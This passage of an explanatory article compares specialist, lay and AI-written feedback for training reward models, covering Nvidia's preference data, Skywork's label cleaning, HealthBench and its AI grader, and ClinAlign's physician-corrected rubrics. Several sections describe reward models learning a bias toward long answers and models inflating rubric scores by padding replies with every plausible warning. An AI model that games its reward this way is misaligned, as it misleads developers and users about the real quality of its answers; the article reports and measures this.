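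The reward model trained only on the software engineers' labels did worst on coding, their own subject. It got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs right, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on the general pool's labels and 66.7% for the one trained on the science graduates' labels. The coding section is so small that one pair changes the score by 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest a mismatch in criteria as the reason. The study's guidelines told the engineers to reward helpful comments and good style as well as correct code, while the benchmark counts only correctness, so the engineers may have judged exactly as instructed.

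The reward models also learned from the labels to favour longer answers, although under the guidelines length should rarely affect the ranking. The reward model trained on the English labels picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The annotators may not have preferred length itself, since the model could have learned it as a shortcut if the better answers in their pairs were usually longer. Agreement rates did not reveal the problem, as the English-language annotators had agreed with one another slightly more than the multilingual ones had.

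The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score gave worse training results than two lower-scoring ones. The researchers used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 by reinforcement learning and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, which held the RM-Bench record. An older Nvidia reward model led to a score of 80.7. However, an AI grader scores Arena Hard, and if it also gives long answers higher scores, it may have rewarded the English reward model's bias toward length.

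Wang and colleagues also argue for specialists on the grounds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire them despite having the strongest AI models. That is decent evidence that these companies believe specialists help, but it doesn't measure the benefit.

Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test, training a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets with the same method. The model trained on Nvidia's new data averaged 68.2% across seven benchmarks, and the one trained on UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset labeled by GPT-4, averaged 68.8%. Training on Nvidia's older human labels gave 63.6%, and training on 100,000 votes by users of a chatbot comparison website gave 61.7%.

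So specialists' labels gave no overall advantage over a 2023 AI model's labels in this comparison. The comparison is loose, because the datasets also differ in size, questions and answers. Most of the benchmarks take their correct labels from AI models or automatic procedures, which could favour AI-labelled training data. On the benchmark built from real users' choices, the Nvidia data was slightly ahead, at 65.5% against 64.4%.

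### The same annotators with and without tools

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI suspected that the main problem with public preference data was wrong labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data hardly improved the reward model. Random errors should have averaged out over so many pairs, so the errors were probably systematic.

To clean the data, the researchers first had AI models describe each pair, noting the kind of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators checked the description and then chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and an AI model to run any code, but they made the final decision. AI models then labelled many more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had judged.

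The researchers tested what the description and the tools contributed by having the same annotators label three similar samples under different conditions. They began each time from the same reward model and averaged its scores over several benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
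| Search engines, AI models and the full procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers checked whether the three samples were about equally useful for training and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that. The same people produced labels that were nearly worthless or clearly useful, depending on what they had to work with.

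AI models on their own did no better than unaided people. In a separate comparison, letting several AI models filter the data without human guidance added only 0.1 points. The benefit came from combining people with AI models, presumably because the models supplied knowledge that the annotators lacked and the annotators caught some of the models' mistakes.

Neither team gave the same tools to experts and non-experts, so the experiments can't show whether tools or credentials matter more. They do show that tools can replace some of what a credential provides. Liu and colleagues found that non-experts could not judge some specialised pairs, and treated AI models with tools as the only practical alternative to paying experts. Tools should be a good substitute for expertise when the annotator knows what to check. For example, a layperson with a search engine can find out that ibuprofen is risky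 with warfarin. But if neither answer mentions the sudden headache, the layperson may never think to look it up, whereas a physician would.

The researchers also tested how well different methods reproduced their human-checked labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched 81% of the labels and AI models alone matched 75%. AI models working with human guidance matched 87%, or 93% when they also saw similar examples. This test favours combining people and AI, because the annotators had used AI tools to make the reference labels.

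A better test of human guidance is to remove it from the whole process. After eight rounds, the reward model scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. Reversing the labels that the researchers' checks had rejected, instead of discarding those pairs, raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance but made almost no difference without it (74.5). Reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. In a later stage of the project, people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals, so the human-guided process was very good at finding wrong labels.

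Each judgement took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

The AI models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their pooled verdicts already beat the researchers' best reward model on JudgeBench, by 87.8% to 83.4%. The reward model was still ahead on the benchmark of real users' choices, by 79.8% to 75.7%. When a question has a correct answer, a developer might now do better to ask several strong AI models than to collect human preferences, although running them costs far more per judgement than running a small reward model.

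The strongest support for Mercor's claim comes from what happened when Liu and colleagues used their reward models to train language models. They compared the new reward model with the company's earlier one, which had the same number of parameters, and averaged the results over four tests:

| Language model | After supervised fine-tuning | With the earlier reward model | With the new reward model |
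|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

The earlier reward model made Llama worse. The language models and the size of the reward model stayed the same, so most of the gap must come from the preference data. The new data was much larger as well as cleaner, with 26 million pairs against about 80,000, but unchecked data had brought little benefit at any size. Mercor is therefore right that feedback can make a large difference between otherwise similar models, though the improvement here came from a small team with good tools and a careful procedure, not from a pool of specialists.

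### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

A developer can also save human labels for the pairs that an AI model probably got wrong. To pick out the 6–7% of pairs that they sent to people, Xu and colleagues used their reward model's scores to compute a gap for each pair:

gap = score of the answer the AI chose − score of the answer it rejected

A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near zero means the reward model learned little that supports the label, and a large negative gap means the label contradicts the pattern.

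The researchers sorted the pairs by gap and looked for the point where the curve bends sharply. If it bent at +2, for example, they kept the labels on pairs above +2 and reversed those on pairs below −2 without human review. People then labeled pairs from −2 upwards until the budget for that round ran out. For the next round, the researchers counted each human label several times, left out some of the doubtful pairs in the middle, and retrained the reward model.

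When Xu and colleagues chose the pairs by gap, the trained language model beat its starting point 58.1% of the time on dialogue, compared with 52.5% when they used the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Without any human input, five rounds of the same procedure left the reward model's accuracy at about 75%, where it had begun.

However, the researchers measured accuracy against labels from the same source as the human training labels. The experiment therefore shows how few labels it takes to reproduce the judgement of one group of annotators, not whether that judgement is right.

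The method also cannot detect mistakes that the AI makes consistently. If the AI always preferred the calmer reply without the emergency warning, the reward model would learn the same preference. The gap would be large and positive, so no physician would see the pair. If the AI chose the warning in a few cases, those correct labels would look like errors and the method might reverse them. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most confident labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data. In medicine, it would make sense for experts to check many more.

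The Skywork team's approach is less exposed to this problem because it looks for mistakes by comparing the reward model with human labels. For every human-labelled pair that the reward model gets wrong, it finds up to eight similar pairs, which AI models label using human examples as a guide. It finds only one similar pair when the reward model is right with 90% confidence. Comparing the reward model with human labels can expose a consistent AI error, unless the human labellers make the same error.

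Even when the method picks the right pairs, people may not be able to agree on how to label them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared how 13 AI models and three doctoral students in political science classified texts from 14 published studies using the same written rules. Disagreement among the AI models was about three times as high on texts where the students disagreed as on texts where they were unanimous. In the half of the tasks with clearer results, the models agreed with any one student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but 66% when the other two disagreed.

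The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish wrong labels from real disagreement, so a developer can't use it to decide what to do about items that divide people. If annotators split 58 to 42 in favour of one answer, the reward model learns a difference of about 0.32. That difference is the same whether 90% of careful judges would prefer that answer and 40% of the labels are wrong, or competent judges really are divided 58 to 42, as clinicians can be over how to reply to someone in distress.

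Clearer instructions may help more than extra labels. For one of the 14 tasks, the researchers rewrote the rules with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students were also the study's authors, and it probably helped that they had written the new rules and already seen the texts. The AI models had neither advantage, yet several of them reached an agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students under the new rules. Two of the weakest models did worse, perhaps because they struggled to follow the longer instructions.

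## HealthBench and the physicians who wrote it

OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark released in May 2025, covers only health, whereas Nvidia's preference data left out medical advice. For HealthBench, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for judging a chatbot's replies in 5,000 conversations. The conversations span 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, and the users include patients and health professionals.

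A language model generated most of the conversations from physicians' lists of kinds of situations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench. The rest came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from a Google dataset of common health searches. After OpenAI filtered out unrealistic or inconsistent conversations, the physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one that remained, with 48,562 criteria in all.

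HealthBench separates three jobs that "expert feedback" usually combines. Physicians write the grading criteria, the models being tested produce the answers, and another AI model grades those answers.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Each criterion describes something an answer might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. In the 3,611 English-language questions the paper took from HealthBench, the median question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

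The score for one answer is

score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points available

and a model's overall score is the average over all conversations. Suppose someone on warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache, and a model replies: "Ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin, so don't take it. Ask your pharmacist what you can take instead." An invented four-item rubric might score the reply like this:

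| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Says that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care | +8 | No | 0 |
| Sends the person to a pharmacist or doctor for an alternative | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Says that a single ibuprofen tablet is safe | −9 | No | 0 |

The reply gets 14 of 22 points, or 64%. A developer learns more from this than from a preference label, because the rubric shows what the reply is missing.

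A longer reply that meets all three positive criteria but adds that one tablet won't hurt earns 22 − 9 = 13 points, or 59%. This dangerous reply scores almost as well as the safe one because points for good content can offset the penalty for bad content. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this compensatory scoring and instead sets a threshold that an answer has to reach. A developer who cares most about rare, serious errors should look at the negative criteria separately from the average.

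### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. To check its marking, OpenAI had physicians do the same task. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, with two to five physicians for each pairing of answer and criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these judgements.

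That figure does not mean GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time but score about 0.44. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians, judged against one another, scored 0.681.

So GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, and a developer loses little by using it for this kind of marking. But that standard is modest, because the physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the items, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause and mostly failed to find one. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%.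 The rest was specific to the item. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions would therefore help, but only a little, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

The check covered only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations. It left out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and a grader that did well on the check could still do badly on those.

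*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a family of open medical models, contains evidence that this gap matters. Its developers graded with Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that did about as well as GPT-4.1 on the physicians' judgements, with a macro-F1 of 0.698. Yet the two graders gave quite different HealthBench scores to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| Grader | Full HealthBench | Hard subset (1,000 conversations) | General criteria only |
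|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the others, where nobody had compared it with physicians. The GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI's own run, so the answers were not identical, but the other two graders marked the same answers and still differed by 9 points. Comparing models' HealthBench scores therefore means little unless the same grader marked them all.

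### How AI graders do elsewhere in healthcare

HealthBench is one of many medical projects that rely on AI graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies compared on percentage agreement, AI graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The median kappa across ten studies was 0.78. Graders generally did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking a hospital summary for factual errors.

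These are good results, but they depend heavily on what a study counts as agreement. One grader's rate of agreement with at least one expert was 0.83 (coincidentally the same number as the median), but its rate of agreement with the majority was only 0.51. When three experts split two to one on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches at least one of them, so the grader can't be wrong by the more generous measure on the items that divide experts.

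The review gives other similar warnings. In one study, raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. A median over published studies is therefore weak evidence that a grader will work on a new task, so a developer still needs some expert judgements to test it.

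*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out a stricter check than "at least one expert". Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria independently judged 159 answers, and their majority verdict became the reference. Still, the AI grader could pass by scoring at or above the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores.

Li and colleagues also warn that a grader may share blind spots with an answering model from the same family. This matters for HealthBench, where an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models. The rubrics should reduce the problem, since a physician has already written down what to look for and the grader only has to recognise it. They help much less with errors that no physician anticipated, because an answer loses points for a false statement only if a criterion covers it.

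### Physicians' answers against models' answers

OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions themselves. Some wrote alone, while others tried to improve AI models' answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians' edits raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, and that physicians who wrote alone did worst. The article also reports that edits no longer improved answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and that these models' own answers outscored those physicians wrote alone.

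This counts against Mercor's claim that experts remain necessary for instruction data, at least in everyday health conversations. By this measure, a developer who paid physicians to correct o3's answers would have seen no improvement. The measure has limits, though. A physician who deletes a false claim gains nothing if no criterion mentions it. GPT-4.1 was also both the grader and one of the models tested. And as OpenAI points out, physicians don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the task may suit a chatbot better.

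Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32, and o3 reached 60, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 (54) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (52). OpenAI later reported 67.2 for GPT-5, and 46.2 on the hard subset, where o3 had scored 31.6. By November 2026 the test hardly distinguished between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a ranking of medical AI, tested eight models of very different strengths on HealthBench and dropped it from the ranking because their scores were so close together.

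### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for medical professionals. Physicians wrote the conversations this time, asking for advice on a patient, a document or a summary of research, as they might at work. OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. About a third came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

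Physicians also wrote answers for comparison, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results:

| Who answered | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
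| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The choice of cases probably didn't favour the models. If anything, cases that physicians designed to trip up AI should have been relatively easy for other physicians.

However, OpenAI built the test, supplied the grader and ran its own models. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, show how much such choices can affect scores. They work for TietAI, which sells a rival system, so they also have a stake in the results. Their system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, scored 62.7 with OpenAI's grader, GPT-5.4, and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. They also found that 115 of the 525 cases include a follow-up question, such as a request to put an earlier answer into a table. OpenAI's standard testing code passes on only the last message, so the system under test may not have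 the information it needs to fill the table. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score of an earlier version of their system by five or six points.

Plain GPT-5.4 beat the physicians by 4.4 points, a gap that choices like these could produce on their own. ChatGPT for Clinicians led by 15 points, which is harder to attribute to those choices.

Newer models have made the question less pressing. The *InclusionMed* team tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional in autumn 2026, running every case eight times with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Their paper breaks the scores down by type of task:

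| Model | Treatment planning | Assessment and diagnosis | Communication with patients | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 67.7 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 21.0 |

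The team sorted the cases into five kinds of healthcare work, including treatment planning and assessment. The first five models in the table scored above 53 on each kind, so their overall scores must all be at least ten points above the physicians' 43.7. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on each, which also puts it ahead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, even though it did not have the clinical workspace.

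These runs address only part of the conflict of interest. Someone other than OpenAI ran the models, but OpenAI still chose the cases and one of its models graded the responses. OpenAI's models led in most categories of HealthBench Professional. On PhysicianBench, which tests how well models carry out tasks in electronic health records, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of the cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. The two tests measure different skills, so these results don't prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI. HealthBench Professional's cases have also been public since April 2026, so developers of later models could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

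### How physicians can fail a test that physicians wrote

Physicians scored 43.7 out of 100 against criteria that other physicians wrote. One likely reason is that physicians writing a rubric try to think of everything a good answer might include, while physicians answering a question include only what seems most important.

Pooling makes the gap wider, because physicians who write a rubric together can set a standard that none of them would reach alone. Suppose there are ten points worth making about a case, and any one physician would think of six. If three physicians contribute to the rubric and their omissions are independent, the chance that all three miss a given point is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so the rubric will contain about 9.4 of the ten points. A fourth physician who also thinks of six will score about 60%. All four are competent, and each would probably accept the missing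 points on seeing them.

An AI model can take seconds to write a long answer that mentions every plausible warning, which earns points on a checklist. Shorter text can lose points for completeness. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness.

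*MeditronFO* reports the same effect, this time as replies grew longer. Training a small open model, Apertus-8B, on medical answers tripled the length of its replies, from about 1,600 characters to 5,000, and raised its HealthBench score from 26.0 to 42.1. The paper then applies a correction from OpenAI's testing code, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. The correction reduced the gain from 16.1 points to 6.1. HealthBench Professional includes a length adjustment in its standard score, so length alone is less likely to explain the models' lead there.

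A low score also doesn't mean that most of an answer is wrong. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, according to the company. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The benchmark cases were much harder, but the numbers also differ because the first is the share of answers that a physician would accept, while the second measures how much of an ideal answer the reply contains. The physicians' benchmark score of 43.7 is likewise a poor measure of how often their advice would have harmed anyone.

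Whatever the reason for the physicians' omissions, they weaken the claim that physicians are needed to write the answers, because a model trained on those answers would learn to leave out the same things. HealthBench is better evidence for the other half of Mercor's case, that experts are necessary for judging hard cases. The models' failings could be identified only because physicians had written down what to look for. However, the experiment didn't test whether an AI model could have written equally good criteria, which the ClinAlign project examines.

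Physicians who set out to write difficult cases can still find serious gaps. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had practising clinicians write five cases with contradictory evidence or scarce resources, and weight each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones, and all three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one case, none of the models linked a patient's kidney failure to its cause, a well-known harmful combination of a diuretic, a blood-pressure drug and an anti-inflammatory painkiller of the same class as ibuprofen.

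The study can't show how often such failures happen. It is very small, with only ten trivial criteria, the researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, and a single obstetric case accounted for 33 of the 55 shared misses. The models are also a generation behind those in the *InclusionMed* results. But AI graders agreed with the clinicians on 93–95% of the criteria, including for answers that missed the point. Once a clinician had written down the decisive inference, an AI model could usually tell whether an answer contained it.

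## ClinAlign and the physicians who corrected an AI's criteria

An experiment at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, comes close to showing whether an AI model can write criteria for scoring medical answers as well as physicians can. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same 7,034 medical questions and varied the scoring criteria. They used criteria drafted by an AI model for one copy and physicians' corrected versions of those drafts for another.

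### From a user's vote to a physician's checklist

Lyu and colleagues pooled 103,575 questions that real users had asked chatbots. They took them from public preference datasets, mainly Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 that called for medical knowledge. Each question came with two AI-written answers and a label showing which one a user or annotator had preferred.

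Three physicians then judged every pair afresh. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The reported kappa is 0.47. (With only two options, kappa could be at most 0.40 at that rate of agreement, so the physicians may also have been able to declare a tie.) Each physician matched the original lay label on 60–64% of pairs, only slightly less often than they matched another physician. Physicians and laypeople seem to want somewhat different things from a medical answer, but the difference is small.

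GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 checkable criteria. One physician flagged wrong items, vague wording and missing checks in the draft, and GPT-5.1 rewrote it. A second physician audited the result. If the two physicians disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

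The 111 physicians were paid $24 an hour for 632.2 hours of this work, or $15,172.80 in total. That is 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. If the hours include the preference labels, those 5.4 minutes covered three comparisons, at least one review and at least one audit, so each took about a minute on average. The experiment therefore tested quick corrections to an AI draft, and physicians who had time to write their own criteria might have added more.

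The uncorrected drafts also reflected some of the physicians' judgement, because GPT-5.1 had been shown which answer the physicians preferred. Comparing the two versions therefore shows what the corrections added, but not how well training would have gone without any physicians.

### Rewarding answers that meet the criteria

Reinforcement learning from rubrics replaces RLHF's reward model with a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate the reward much like a HealthBench score, dividing the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria.

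The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in ClinAlign, and an AI grader marks each one against the rubric. A procedure called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. Two say that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care and score 0.8 each. Four give sound advice without the warning and score 0.6, and two vague ones score 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. The answers with the warning therefore get an advantage of +1.3, the vague ones get −1.3, and the other four get zero. Over many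 such rounds, the model gives the warning more often.

Nobody has to write an example answer, but the method can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, as with preference training on a model's own answers. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Lyu and colleagues chose this method after supervised fine-tuning had failed in a pilot. They divided HealthBench into 3,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing. For each training question, they gave GPT-5.1 the physicians' criteria and a physician's ideal answer, had it write three answers, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to reproduce them. Qwen's score on the training questions rose from 41.3 to about 52, but its score on the test questions fluctuated with no lasting gain. The model had apparently learned what to say about the training questions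 but not how to work out what a new question needs.

One pilot with one small model does not show that imitation never works in medicine. MeditronFO's developers raised a small model's HealthBench score considerably by training it on medical answers, though longer replies accounted for much of the gain.

### What the corrections added

The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores before training and after training on each kind of criteria. The fifth column is for criteria generated from general principles. Reasoning, understanding and safety are parts of LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, and the last two rows come from Arena-Hard-v2, a set of difficult general requests.

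| Test | Before training | AI drafts | Corrected by physicians | From principles | Physicians' part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 1.7 of 17.7 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 4.1 of 10.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 6.9 of 6.9 |
| Medical language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 3.3 of 6.1 |
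| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 | −3.6 |
| Hard general requests | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 4.8 of 24.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 | 4.8 of 42.1 |

On HealthBench Hard, the physicians' corrections account for about a tenth of the gain, or 1.7 points, and even that may be chance. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, tested a similar model on the benchmark three times without retraining it and got scores from 37.9 to 40.0, a difference of 2.1 points.

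The corrections account for about 39% of the gain on HealthBench as a whole, a firmer result because the full test has five times as many questions as the hard subset. The full test includes the hard questions, so the corrections must have added about 4.7 points on the other 4,000. The physicians helped most on the questions that models found easier, which is the opposite of what Mercor's claim about hard cases would predict. However, "hard" here means hard for AI models, and a physician might have chosen different questions.

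The model trained on the uncorrected drafts scored higher on safety, 85.3 against 81.7, although safety is where one would most expect physicians to help. Both versions scored far above the untrained model. Lyu and colleagues credit the corrections with making advice about urgent cases more consistent, but this score does not support that claim. GPT-5.1 had been told to focus on safety when writing the drafts, so they may already have contained plenty of safety items, which other additions would then have diluted. The 3.6-point gap is reported without a margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the corrections did harm, but it gives no sign that they made the model safer.

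The physicians' corrections improved results on most of the other tests and accounted for all of the gain in medical reasoning. A developer might well consider that worth $2.16 a question. But with the uncorrected drafts alone, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 21.2 on HealthBench Hard, about the same as the 20.8 scored by GPT-5.1 Instant, a version of the model that had drafted the criteria.

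### Turning corrections into principles

The physicians kept making the same kinds of correction, so Lyu and colleagues looked for a way to reuse their work. They sorted the finished rubrics by how urgent the question was, how much information was missing, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wanted done. An AI model grouped similar criteria within each category and summarised each group in a sentence. Physicians edited the summaries into 119 principles. They also added advice before and after surgery, a kind of task that the AI's early groupings had mostly missed.

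For a new question, GPT-5.1 picks the categories, looks up the matching principles and turns them into specific criteria. The warfarin question might count as "conditionally emergent", meaning the answer cannot rule out a serious risk. Under one principle for that category, the answer should use calm language, give steps in order of priority, and include advice on when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.1 could turn that principle into a criterion about sudden, severe headaches, although no physician had seen the question.

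On the original 7,034 questions, criteria made this way did about as well as the individually corrected ones on HealthBench and somewhat worse on the other tests, but they cost almost nothing to extend to new questions. Lyu and colleagues added 16,872 questions without further case-by-case review, which raised the scores to 27.2 on HealthBench Hard, 52.9 on the full test and 87.2 on safety. Spread over all 23,906 questions, the physicians' work cost about 63 cents per question. With the same data, a larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 33.4 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 31.6 for OpenAI's o3.

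Part of that improvement came from having more questions. In a separate test with computing held constant, scores rose steadily as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model on the extra questions with ordinary AI drafts, so nobody knows how much the principles contributed.

General criteria probably have to be fitted to each question. When Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", to every question, it did worse than criteria written for each question. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which also tries to reuse general health criteria, reports that these can replace criteria people write for each question, both in training and as guidance while a model answers.

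The Chinese company Baichuan reused its experts' choices to train a model to write rubrics. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the company first let AI models write the rubrics and found that they were too uniform and missed important points. Clinical experts then decided what the criteria should cover, selected the best AI-written candidates for each case and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. AI models expanded these examples into a larger training set for the rubric-writing model.

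On 100 cases, the trained writer's criteria were 92.7% consistent with the experts' selections. The comparison was very lenient because GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same aspect of an answer, so two quite different requirements about a diagnosis could match. The resulting medical model scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard, but Baichuan did not report how it would have scored without the experts' selections.

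### Criteria written with less help from physicians

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of physicians and AI models as authors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| An AI grader's rating, without criteria | 23.9% |
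| An AI grader's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, with a reference answer to draw on | 35.9% |

The physicians' criteria had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the criteria in the test. AI-written criteria still did as well when the AI had a reference answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells human-made data, so this result goes against their employer's commercial interest.

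The reference answers served as a proxy for expert guidance, and giving them to the AI that wrote the criteria added 3.9 points. The model that only imitated experts' answers came last. So an expert's answer can help an AI model identify what matters about a case even if it is a poor example to copy. Asking a physician for an answer is also a much smaller request than asking for a weighted checklist.

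Zhu and colleagues, also at Ant Group, built their criteria without physicians. Three AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question, using a reference answer where one existed. A fourth model removed faulty criteria, and the researchers kept only those that all three models had proposed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored between 23.6 and 26.0 on HealthBench Hard when trained on criteria from a single AI model, and 32.7 when trained on the shared criteria. Two changes to the scoring raised that to 39.0.

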